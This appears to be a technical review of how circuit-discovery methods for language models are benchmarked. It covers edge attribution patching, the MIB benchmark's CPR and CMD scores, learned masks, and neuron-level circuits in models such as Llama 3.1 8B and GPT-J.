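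InterpBench is a set of small transformers, each trained to contain a chosen circuit. During training, researchers copy one unit's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and penalise the model unless its output changes exactly as the intended program's would. If the unit has no role in the program, the output must stay the same. The correct circuit is therefore known in advance, as it is in compiled models, but the weights look more like an ordinary model's because they come from gradient descent.

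For models like GPT-2 small, the only known circuits to test a method against are ones that researchers traced by hand. Syed and colleagues point out two problems with these circuits. They contain mistakes, so a method can score lower for finding a real part of the circuit that researchers missed. They also don't exist for behaviours that nobody has explained yet, which is where an automatic method would be most useful.

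### ROC curves over edges

Conmy and colleagues treated circuit discovery as a classification problem, in which each edge is either in the key or not. Two rates describe how well a method does:

- the *true-positive rate* is the share of the key's edges that the method includes;
- the *false-positive rate* is the share of all other edges that it includes.

A strict threshold gives low true-positive and false-positive rates, and a lenient one gives high rates. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over many thresholds gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). The area under it, or AUC, is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random guessing. If the method ranks the edges, the AUC is the probability that a random edge from the answer key ranks above a random edge from outside it.

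A method can have a high AUC even when most of the edges it finds are outside the key, because the key contains so few of the model's edges. Suppose the key has 100 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and a method finds 90 of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. This result is close to the ideal corner of the ROC plot. But 1% of the other 31,900 edges is 319, so only 90 of the method's 409 edges (22%) are in the key.

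### How ACDC and edge attribution patching scored

The original 2023 tests compared ACDC with subnetwork probing and HISP, an older method that ranks components by a gradient-based importance score. ACDC had the highest AUC on the indirect-object task, the Greater-Than task and the list-reversing Tracr model. On Greater-Than, one run selected 68 edges, all of which were in the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of the circuit's component types. This result doesn't show how many of the circuit's edges the run missed.

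Conmy and colleagues also reported that ACDC was not robust. On both Tracr models, it did poorly when it patched in corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly, at any positive threshold, when it patched in zeros. This is likely because the corrupted input shares some information with the clean one. To reverse a list, the model needs each token's position, which is the same in both inputs. Patching corrupted activations into the edge that carries the positions therefore changes nothing, so ACDC deletes the edge, whereas patching in zeros removes the positions.

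In tests by Syed and colleagues, edge attribution patching (EAP) beat ACDC on two of three circuits that researchers had found by hand. On the third, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had EAP scores beyond ±0.25.

This result was strange because EAP is supposed to approximate the patching that ACDC does exactly, yet its scores matched the measured effects only weakly. In the docstring model, they also overstated those effects by a factor of about two. Errors like that don't affect the ROC curve or its AUC, because doubling every score leaves the edges in the same order.

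### High overlap with no recovery

A circuit can closely match a hand-found circuit and still fail to produce the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues measured the recovery of the smallest EAP circuit that contained 90% of the nodes in the hand-found indirect-object circuit. It was 0%, compared with 51% for the equivalent Greater-Than circuit.

Suppose information in a circuit flows from A to B to C to the output. A method finds all three nodes but replaces the edge from B to C with a direct edge from A to C that carries nothing useful. Node overlap is 100%, but recovery is 0 because C now gets a corrupted value from B and the answer never reaches the output. Counting edges would show that one is missing, but it would give every missing edge the same weight, whether or not the behaviour depends on it.

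The repeated Edge Pruning runs showed that circuits of similar quality can differ in many of their edges, so low overlap with one hand-found circuit is weak evidence that a method has failed.

Hanna and colleagues compared methods by recovery instead, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They built circuits of increasing size, starting at 30 edges, and removed dead ends. They aimed for at least 85% recovery from 1–2% of the model's edges. EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) matched or beat plain EAP on recovery, although both methods overlapped well with the reference circuits. Circuits built from exact patching effects did better than both on some tasks.

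Recovery has weaknesses too. With some kinds of ablation, the worse of two circuits can score higher. But recovery at least tests whether the selected parts work together, and later benchmarks rely on it.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

By 2025, each new method came with its own choice of tasks, metrics and baselines. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, proposed a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track has four tasks:

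- the indirect-object task;
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt contains the answer;
- ARC, a set of school science questions in an easy and a hard version.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-2 small answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly, so it is used only for the indirect-object task. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into single digits, so only Llama is tested on arithmetic.

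Every prompt comes with a fixed corrupted prompt. The benchmark tests a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with those from the corrupted prompt, then computing recovery from the logit difference. Anyone can submit circuits for testing on a private test set. For the indirect-object task, this set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

The benchmark measures recovery with circuits containing 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges, so that the result doesn't depend on a single size threshold. Methods that select whole nodes are measured on the same scale, with each node counted as all of its outgoing edges. Including one node therefore adds many edges to the circuit, which Mueller and colleagues give as the likely reason why circuits made of nodes score badly.

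The benchmark also has a rule for selecting part of a node, but its "neuron" is any coordinate of any hidden vector, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity. In an MLP block, a "neuron" is a coordinate of the block's output, which has no privileged basis. The published comparison of methods covers edges and whole components.

### Two scores for one curve

Let $f(k)$ be the recovery of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges. Two numbers summarise the curve:

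$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. The benchmark estimates both areas by joining the measured points with straight lines.

Here are two made-up methods on a shorter list of sizes:

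| Edges kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.23 | 0.33 |

For method A, CPR is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.91, where each term is the width of an interval times the average recovery over it. B scores better on CPR because its circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, but A scores better on CMD because its circuits stay closer to the full model.

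Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid. They suggest using CPR to find the parts of the model that help with a task, and CMD to explain everything the model does on that task, including what lowers its performance.

Circuit sizes don't count equally toward CPR. More than half of method A's CPR comes from circuits with at least half of the model's edges. Four of the benchmark's ten sizes are 1% or less, but together they span only 0.9% of the horizontal axis, so a method could be excellent at finding tiny circuits and still gain almost no CPR from them.

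### Does CMD reward finding suppressive parts?

Mueller and colleagues present CMD as the score for methods that find any component with a strong effect, positive or negative. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes it more narrowly, as a test of whether the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does, which fits the formula better.

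Suppose four heads add 3, 1, 1 and −1 to the logit difference, their effects are additive, and ablating all of them gives 0. The full model scores 4. A circuit that leaves out the suppressive head and one of the weaker helpful heads also scores 4, so its recovery is exactly 1, which is ideal under CMD. Adding the suppressive head lowers recovery to 0.75 and makes CMD worse. Including that head improves CMD only when the circuit already overshoots the full model's score, as it would with all three helpful heads.

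A method can therefore get a low CMD without finding the suppressive parts, as long as the circuit's total is close to the full model's at most sizes.

There is a further catch in reading the two scores side by side. For any one series of circuits, the average distance from 1 can't be smaller than the distance of the average from 1:

$$\text{CMD} \;\ge\; |1 - \text{CPR}|$$

On the indirect-object task in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. A CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20 for the same circuits, so the two figures must come from different circuits, presumably one series built by ranking edges by signed score and another by absolute score. A method can therefore rank near the top on both metrics without finding any circuit that does well on both.

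### What the benchmark found

This table combines results from Mueller and colleagues and from Arad and colleagues. The AUC column gives scores on a model that Mueller and colleagues trained, in the style of InterpBench, to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task. The last two rows are entries to the 2025 shared task.

| Method | AUC, known circuit | CMD, indirect object, GPT-2 | CPR, indirect object, GPT-2 | CMD, colour questions, Llama | CPR, colour questions, Llama |
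|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | – | 0.74 | – |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.30 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Node scores with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 1.87 |
| Hybrid ensemble | – | 0.03 | 2.43 | – | – |
| Stable-edge selection | – | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.45 | 1.22 |

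Mueller and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG was the best method on average, but it is not the best on every task. Plain EAP has a lower CMD on the colour questions in Llama. It also has a lower CMD on the difficult science questions, by a similar margin (0.18, against 0.22 for EAP-IG).

On the colour questions in Llama, the node scores have the highest CPR in the table, but their CMD, for which lower is better, is more than three times that of EAP.

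Exact patching, which gradient scores are meant to approximate, did best on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small but worse than random at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because each run takes so long. They also note that exact patching measures each edge separately and so misses interactions. UGS, a learned-mask method, considers many edges at once, but it only matched EAP-IG on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and did much worse on the colour questions in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.20 against 0.08 for EAP-IG.

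The best replacement value for computing EAP scores also differed between the known-circuit test and the recovery test. On the known circuit, mean activations gave an AUC of 0.78, above the 0.73 from corrupted activations. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, corrupted activations did better, with a CMD of 0.03 compared with 0.29 for mean activations (lower is better). The two tests used different models, so this is not a clean comparison. The recovery test also ablates with corrupted activations, which gives an advantage to scores computed the same way.

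### The 2025 shared task

Arad and colleagues ran a competition on the benchmark in 2025. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, all of which worked on the connections between components.

Mondorf's team combined existing methods. One entry averaged the scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. Another used EAP-IG scores as starting values for Edge Pruning, much like HAP. The hybrid ensemble averaged the Edge Pruning scores with the other three sets, and raised the best CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small from 2.30 to 2.43. The team submitted results for only three model-task pairs, all involving the two smallest models.

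Nikankin's team kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how it picked edges from them. An edge can help on some samples of the data and hurt on others, so the team recomputed the scores on many resamples and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. It also set a quota for edges with positive scores and filled the remaining places by absolute score, to control directly how many suppressive edges entered the circuit. It then chose the set of edges with a solver instead of the usual greedy search.

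Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping inconsistent edges keeps circuits closer to the full model. This approach matched or slightly improved on the best CMD for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and Qwen. It did worse on the colour questions in Llama, where its CMD was 0.45, five times that of plain EAP.

The third team, Brunello's, scored whole paths from input to output and reached a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. On the same task in Qwen, it reached 0.57, where random ranking gets 0.72. Good results on GPT-2 small clearly can't replace tests on other models. The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small also leaves little room for improvement on CMD. Most of the leading methods are within 0.01 of one another there, and a gap that small is weak evidence that one is better.

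### Ranking heads without corrupted prompts

All the methods so far need corrupted prompts to compute their scores. *Beyond Patching* instead uses paraphrases, with 100 examples per task and five wordings of each example. It takes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights and averages it over the five wordings to reduce the influence of any one phrasing. A singular value decomposition within each layer then finds the few directions that account for most of the gradients across examples. A head scores highly if it has a large share in those directions and the gradients for its layer's heads point roughly the same way on every example.

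The method still needs a wrong answer for each prompt, because the loss compares the right answer with the wrong one. The test of the finished ranking also uses corrupted prompts.

On the indirect-object task, the spectral method's ten top-ranked heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit found by hand. EAP-IG's top ten did too, so comparing the top ten heads with that circuit doesn't distinguish the two methods. When the researchers patched heads in order of rank on six tasks, the spectral method performed close to three EAP variants. On four of those tasks, it outperformed all three within the first ten heads.

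The direction of the patching test isn't entirely clear. The formula restores clean activations in a corrupted run, but the results caption describes patching in corrupted activations. The two directions can rank the same heads differently.

The main comparison covers only the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The method also scores MLP blocks, but only as two whole weight matrices per layer, so it can't identify which neurons matter. The comparison doesn't include CPR or CMD scores, so the method isn't ranked on the benchmark.

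### Matryoshka attribution

The largest jump in those standings came in September 2026. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports first place on the official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

Their method is a learned mask that covers every circuit size in one training run. Each unit $i$ has a trainable score $s_i$. At every step, the method picks a random number of units to keep, $k$, and sets the mask values to

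$$z_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i z_i = k$$

Suppose four units have scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. For $k$ = 2, $c_k$ is 0 and the mask values are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. For $k$ = 1, $c_k$ is about −1.7 and the mask values fall to 0.58, 0.33, 0.06 and 0.02. The units keep the same order for every $k$, so each smaller circuit sits inside the larger ones, which is why the method is named after Russian dolls. The method needs no sparsity penalty because $k$ already fixes how much of the model stays on.

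The method starts out very close to integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent gives scores proportional, on average, to a version of integrated gradients that moves all units together and weights the middle of the path most heavily. The scores also have their mean subtracted. Later steps differ from integrated gradients because the current scores determine which units are ablated when the next gradient is taken.

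The leaderboard score needs careful interpretation because the benchmark ranks circuits by CPR, which is built from the logit difference, the same quantity that Arora and colleagues trained their masks to maximise. An average CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' recovery, averaged over all sizes, was more than five times that of the full model. By the inequality above, their average CMD must be at least 4.6, far worse than the roughly 0.7 of a random ranking. These circuits are very good at promoting the right answer, but they greatly exaggerate the model's behaviour.

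Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR on two grounds. Recovery has no upper limit, so overshoot at some circuit sizes can make up for failure at others. Large circuits also dominate the score. A random ranking gets about 0.25 only because recovery climbs from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it.

They propose a second measure, *compactness*. For each circuit size, let $c(k)$ be the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the corrupted prompt's answer. Compactness averages this share on a logarithmic scale of size:

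$$\text{compactness} = \frac{1}{\log k_{\max} - \log k_{\min}} \int c(k)\; d(\log k)$$

Compactness caps a circuit's score at 1 at every size, so exaggeration is no longer rewarded. Circuits with 0.1% to 1% of the units get a third of the weight, compared with under 1% in CPR. However, a narrow win counts as much as a wide one, so compactness doesn't measure how closely a circuit matches the model's confidence.

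### Gradient scores and learned masks on neurons

Arora and colleagues extended the benchmark to MLP neurons, so theirs is the only comparison here that scores the kind of neurons a neuron mask needs. They used Llama 3.1 8B and added four subject-verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks. They counted each neuron separately at each token, so a ten-token prompt has about 4.6 million units to rank. They also tested neurons and attention heads together.

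Matryoshka attribution had the highest CPR for every kind of unit, including neurons. The results were closer on compactness, where it beat integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and came just behind for others. Drawing small values of $k$ more often during training put it ahead on compactness but lowered its CPR somewhat. So the large advantage of learned masks on the leaderboard's measure mostly disappears when the test emphasizes small circuits and doesn't count overshoot.

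Arora and colleagues tested two older kinds of learned mask, including one that uses the hard concrete distribution, and trained each at a single fixed sparsity. These masks had lower compactness than even the plain gradient score. Training a separate mask for each of many sparsities helped, but the results were still worse than those of Matryoshka attribution and took about 50 times as much computation.

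The weaker gradient methods seem to misrank MLP blocks. When Arora and colleagues compared rankings of whole components, these methods agreed with Matryoshka attribution's learned masks about attention heads but not about MLP blocks. Exact patching and the better gradient methods agreed with the masks. The comparison treats each block as one unit, so it can't show whether the weaker methods also misrank the neurons inside it.

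## Neuron masks tested by ablating the rest of the model

Nobody knows in advance which neurons in a pretrained language model make up the correct circuit for a task, so the main evidence for a neuron mask is its score on the ablation test. A high score is easier to reach when more of the model is left intact. For example, if all the attention heads are intact, they can still carry information from earlier words to the end of the prompt, and the neurons in the mask only have to do the rest of the computation.

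### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues used four types of unfinished sentence. In each, the next word should be a verb that agrees with the subject:

| Type of sentence | Example | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
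| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each type, they chose the masks from 300 pairs of sentences and measured the logit difference on 40 new pairs. They ablated only MLP neurons, so every attention head kept running. The baseline also kept the heads and ablated all the MLP neurons, so an empty mask has a recovery of exactly 0.

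About 200 neurons chosen by relevance patching (RelP) were enough for near-perfect recovery, averaged over the four types. Masks chosen by integrated gradients had to be larger. RelP's advantage may be specific to small units. When Arora and colleagues scored the edges between whole components in Llama on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, RelP and plain edge attribution patching had the same average CMD, 0.08.

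In the figure of 200, the same neuron at two different tokens is two separate candidates. "The secretaries near the cars" is six tokens long, including a start marker, which gives about 2.75 million candidates, and the mask keeps less than 0.01% of them. The mask probably contains fewer than 200 distinct neurons, because the same neuron can enter it at several tokens. In a larger mask of 500 for sentences of this type, neuron 12,056 of layer 19, which responds to plural subjects, appears at the subject, the preposition and the last word.

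The larger mask also shows how much the neurons rely on the intact heads. At the subject and the preposition, it mostly contains middle-layer neurons that respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. At the last word, it contains late-layer neurons that respond to the form of the verb. Only attention can move information from "secretaries" to "cars", so the neurons at the last word depend on heads that the test did not ablate.

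It is unclear which replacement values the agreement tests used. The main text specifies mean ablation, but according to an appendix, these tests substituted activations from the other sentence in the pair. Those activations push the model towards the wrong verb, whereas mean activations favour neither verb, so the two kinds of ablation can give different recoveries for the same mask.

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment without the second sentence of each pair, scoring each neuron against zero. Neuron masks were still considerably smaller than masks over the other representations they tried, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Both findings held with both mean and zero ablation. With paired data, neurons also had an advantage over MLP outputs in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and neuron circuits in the 2B model were again about 100 times smaller.

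The distribution of the scores helps explain the factor of 100. Neuron scores vary more than output-coordinate scores and include more extreme values, so the top few neurons account for more of the total score than the top few output coordinates do. The top neurons also come from layers throughout the model, while the highest-scoring output coordinates are concentrated in the last two layers.

Arora and colleagues tested how many of the connections between a mask's neurons matter by taking the top 1,000 neurons and removing the edges with the weakest scores. With about 100,000 edges left, recovery was above 80%. They describe these as 10% of the candidate edges, but they are 20% of the 500,000 that the paper gives as the maximum per sentence. That leaves an average of about 100 edges per neuron, too many to follow by eye.

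### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Many researchers responded to superposition by setting neurons aside and training *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon$$

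Here $g$ is a nonlinearity and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The coordinates of $f$ are the SAE's features. Training keeps most of them at zero on any one input, which is meant to make each feature represent a single concept.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with existing SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, each of which has eight times as many features as the vector it reconstructs has coordinates. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, a circuit of neurons had to be somewhat larger than a circuit of SAE features to work as well. With RelP, neurons did as well as the features of SAEs trained on MLP outputs, so circuit size gives no reason to prefer SAE features on this task.

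The unit count slightly favoured the SAEs, because the error $\varepsilon$ could enter a circuit as a single unit even though it is a whole vector and may contain many things the dictionary missed. Neurons have no such error term, because they are parts of the model itself.

Two circuits of the same size can differ in how easy they are to understand. The automatically generated description of neuron 12,056 mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") and references to objects or concepts. Arora and colleagues found the neuron's link to plural subjects only by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

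### Addition in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, needed a much larger mask for arithmetic. They worked mainly with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that solves 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They ranked its neurons by attribution patching, kept the top 4,587 and mean-ablated the rest. The model still completed 80% of the prompts correctly.

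GPT-J has 458,752 neurons, the same number as Llama 3.1 8B. The mask holds 1% of them and is about 23 times as large as the one for agreement. This doesn't mean that addition uses 23 times as many neurons, because the agreement test compares only two verbs, while the addition test requires the right number to score higher than every other token.

Whether 80% is a good result depends on which prompts Kantamneni and Tegmark used. They state that their patching experiments included only sums that GPT-J solves. If that applies here, the masked model failed one in five sums that the intact model solves. If they tested on all the sums, the masked model did almost as well as the intact one.

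The attention heads weren't candidates for ablation, so they kept running. A figure caption suggests that the ranking covered only neurons at the last token, in which case the neurons at all earlier tokens probably stayed intact too.

Kantamneni and Tegmark judged the mask by accuracy because ablating some neurons raised their usual metric but lowered accuracy. They call the metric a logit difference, but it is the change in the right answer's logit and isn't compared with the logit of any wrong answer. If ablation raises the right answer's logit from 15 to 17 but raises the logit of a number ten too low from 14 to 18, the metric goes up by 2 and the model now gives the wrong answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest a different explanation, that ablation greatly boosts the right answer on some prompts and does nothing on others.

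They then tested a claim about what the neurons in the mask compute. In GPT-J, numbers lie on a kind of helix. One coordinate grows with the number, and the others go round circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds two numbers by rotating along these circles, like the hand of a clock. They therefore modelled each neuron's value before the nonlinearity as

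$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[\, c_t\, t + \sum_{T\,\in\,\{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}\,(t - d_{T,t})\right)\right]$$

The formula uses 27 fitted constants per neuron (each $c$ and $d$) instead of a separate value for each of the 10,000 sums. When Kantamneni and Tegmark set the neurons in the mask to the formula's values and ablated all the others, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. This is decent evidence that the neurons respond to the helices. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step in which neurons turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a + b$.

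### Arithmetic in symbols, words and code

Nikankin and colleagues, who also studied GPT-J, had reached a different conclusion by examining the neurons that matter for arithmetic. They argued that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Many neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern, and together they produce the right answer.

The two accounts overlap, because a neuron whose value repeats every 10 in $a + b$ also responds to the last digit of the result. Finding the mask doesn't show which description is better.

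Naganna and colleagues asked whether the same neurons work when a problem's format changes. They wrote each problem in symbols, as Python code and as a word problem, and scored neurons separately for each format. In every layer from 16 onwards, they took the top $k$ neurons for each format and kept only those on all three lists. They tested this shared mask on up to 100 new problems for each operator and format, mean-ablating all the other neurons in these layers.

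In Llama 3 8B, recovery on addition and subtraction approached its maximum at about 100 to 500 neurons per layer, or 0.7% to 3.5% of the neurons in the ablated layers. Recovery rose more gradually on multiplication and division. The size of the mask is uncertain because these numbers may count neurons before the three lists were compared, in which case the shared mask is smaller. Naganna and colleagues also write that they kept only 200 neurons per layer for all later analyses, which is inconsistent with results at 500.

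The test left every attention head and the first 16 layers of neurons intact. To justify starting the ablation at layer 16, Naganna and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the residual stream. From layer 19 onwards, the probes were right more than half the time. So in 13 of the 16 ablated layers, the answer is often already present, and much of the mask may be passing it to the output instead of calculating it. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a similar division in GPT-J, where layers 14 to 18 build the answer and later layers mostly turn it into logits.

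The same point affects a second experiment by Naganna and colleagues. They took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, with up to 600 pairs for each direction of transfer, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures on addition and subtraction and 80–85% on multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

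Naganna and colleagues infer that the model fails because of the state of a shared circuit, not because it uses a different circuit. The experiment shows that these neurons can carry the right answer to the output. But if they hold a finished answer, copying their activations into a failed run would correct it wherever the error began, including in an attention head or an early layer.

Naganna and colleagues also labeled the shared neurons by the heuristics they respond to. On average, only 30.6% got exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, although the sets overlapped substantially.

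### Repeated segments in proteins

The test in *Induction Meets Biology* leaves the fewest attention heads running of the dense-model tests here. The model, ESM-3, reads a protein as a sequence of amino acids. Its task is to fill in a hidden amino acid in a segment that occurs twice, with some differences between the copies. ESM-3 gets 79% of these right, and the researchers used only those examples.

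They first found a circuit of whole components on 500 sequences, and tested circuits on another 500. They measured the log-probability of the correct amino acid. To ablate a component, they replaced its activations with those from an altered protein, in which evolutionarily similar amino acids replace those in the other copy of the segment. A circuit with about 17% of the components reached their target of 85% recovery. It included most of the MLP blocks but only a small fraction of the attention heads.

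Next, they ranked the neurons in each of the circuit's MLP blocks by absolute score and kept an increasing percentage from the top. Recovery was about 80% when they kept roughly 3% per layer, compared with 85% when they kept the whole blocks. So most of the neurons in those blocks added little, even though most of the model's heads were also ablated. They kept the same percentage in every layer, so the mask may be larger than necessary if some layers matter less than others.

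Some of the neurons in the mask respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids, which often replace one another in evolution. These neurons could plausibly help the model find repeats whose copies have diverged. Other neurons are more active inside repeated segments, and the researchers found that these make the correct answer less likely. The mask could include them because the researchers ranked neurons by the absolute value of their scores.

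### Neurons that matter and neurons that respond

Mask tests rarely compare attribution with a natural alternative, choosing the neurons that respond most clearly to the thing under study. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) compared the two approaches in SARMAE, a vision model that reconstructs hidden patches of radar images. Radar images contain a grainy noise called speckle, and 36 of the model's neurons reliably respond more strongly to speckle than to other textures.

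They ran the model on a noisy image and replaced chosen neurons' activations with those from a run on the clean image. They left the rest of the model running, so this was not a keep-only test. They measured reconstruction quality by correlation with the true scene, and recovery as the share of the lost quality that the clean activations restored. In the deeper layers, neurons chosen by attribution recovered 18.8%. The same number of speckle-selective neurons recovered −3.1%, meaning that restoring their clean activations made the reconstruction slightly worse.

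In the first MLP block, Singh and Krishna compared three ways of choosing 64 of its 3,072 neurons. They picked the set size on one group of scenes and tested the neurons on 72 new ones:

| How they chose the 64 neurons | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Attribution score | 44.7% |
| Largest change in activation between clean and noisy images | 29.1% |
| At random (three sets) | 0.2–5.1% |

The benefit came from information about the particular scene. Clean activations from a different scene, adjusted to make the edit the same size, gave −20.2%. Restoring the 64 neurons still produced 96.5% of the gain when Singh and Krishna held all 36 speckle-selective neurons at their noisy values.

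However, the choice of neurons depended on the metric. The 64 neurons had no clear effect when the task was classifying land cover instead of reconstructing the image. These results come from one vision model, but they are a good reason not to assume that neurons which fire on arithmetic produce the answers.

### Models trained to be sparse

Masks for dense models are a small share of the model but still contain hundreds or thousands of neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* measured how much smaller circuits get when training forces most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The paper compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted the training data equally well, using 20 simple tasks about Python code.

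For each task, they used learned masks to search for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its mean over the training data. The candidates included neurons, attention channels, and the points where each layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, so no attention block stayed intact by default.

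The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given loss. Size is the number of edges, where an edge is a non-zero weight between two units in the circuit. Part of the gap follows from this definition. In a dense model, ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges, while the same units in a sparse model might have only a dozen. The ratio could therefore be well below 16 if size were measured in neurons.

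Circuits with few edges are easier to understand. One sparse circuit, with 12 units and 9 edges, determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for one type of mark and a negative activation for the other. An attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The 100,000 edges in the agreement circuit suggest that tracing connections this way in a dense model would be much harder.

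*Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) describes a model with sparse activations instead of sparse weights. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the highest activations stay on at each token. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the researchers added neurons one at a time and zeroed all the others. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability the model gave to "eat".

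They repeated the search on 15 other prompts. In 14 cases, 50 or fewer neurons reached the same level, with a median of 12. The median is 0.03% of the model's 40,960 neurons, but the test removed less than that percentage suggests, because at most 40 neurons are on at any token and zeroing a neuron that is already off changes nothing.

Finding a circuit that works on one prompt is also easier than finding a mask that works across a whole task. The researchers searched and tested on the same prompt, so there is no evidence that the 11 neurons would work on another sentence. Their 95% is the circuit's probability divided by the full model's, without subtracting the probability that remains when all the neurons are off, so it isn't directly comparable with recovery.

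*Sparse Transformer* compares how understandable its neurons are with those of dense models, but not how many neurons a circuit needs. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 random neurons, then used it to guess which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Sparsity therefore accounts for most of the improvement over the same-loss model, and the extra neurons for a little of it.

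### What a small mask shows about a dense model

The main tests differ in almost every respect that affects the size of the mask:

| Study | Model | Neurons kept | Replacement value | Left running | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | about 200, counted per token | mean | all heads | near-perfect recovery |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 4,587 | mean | all heads, perhaps neurons at earlier tokens | 80% of prompts correct |
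| Naganna and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 100–500 per late layer | mean | all heads, all neurons before layer 16 | near-maximum recovery on addition and subtraction |
| *Induction Meets Biology* | ESM-3 | about 3% per layer in the circuit | value on an altered protein | the circuit's heads | about 80% recovery |
| *Sparse Transformer* | five-layer sparse model | median of 12 | zero | all heads | at least 95% of the token's probability |

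Since the tests are so different, we can't use mask sizes to rank tasks by how many neurons they need. Each size is an upper bound for its own test, and a better way of scoring neurons can lower it, as RelP did for agreement.

Still, the results count against the view that superposition makes neurons useless as units. If Llama needed small contributions from hundreds of thousands of neurons to produce "is" or "are" correctly, a mask of 200 neurons could not have restored that ability. The agreement result is the strongest evidence because its baseline left the same heads running as the test did, so those heads alone can't explain the recovery.

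The mask restores only part of the behaviour. If the averages used for mean ablation come from similar sentences, they can still carry information to later layers that a verb comes next. The mask then only has to supply what varies between sentences, which in the agreement task is mainly whether the subject is singular or plural.

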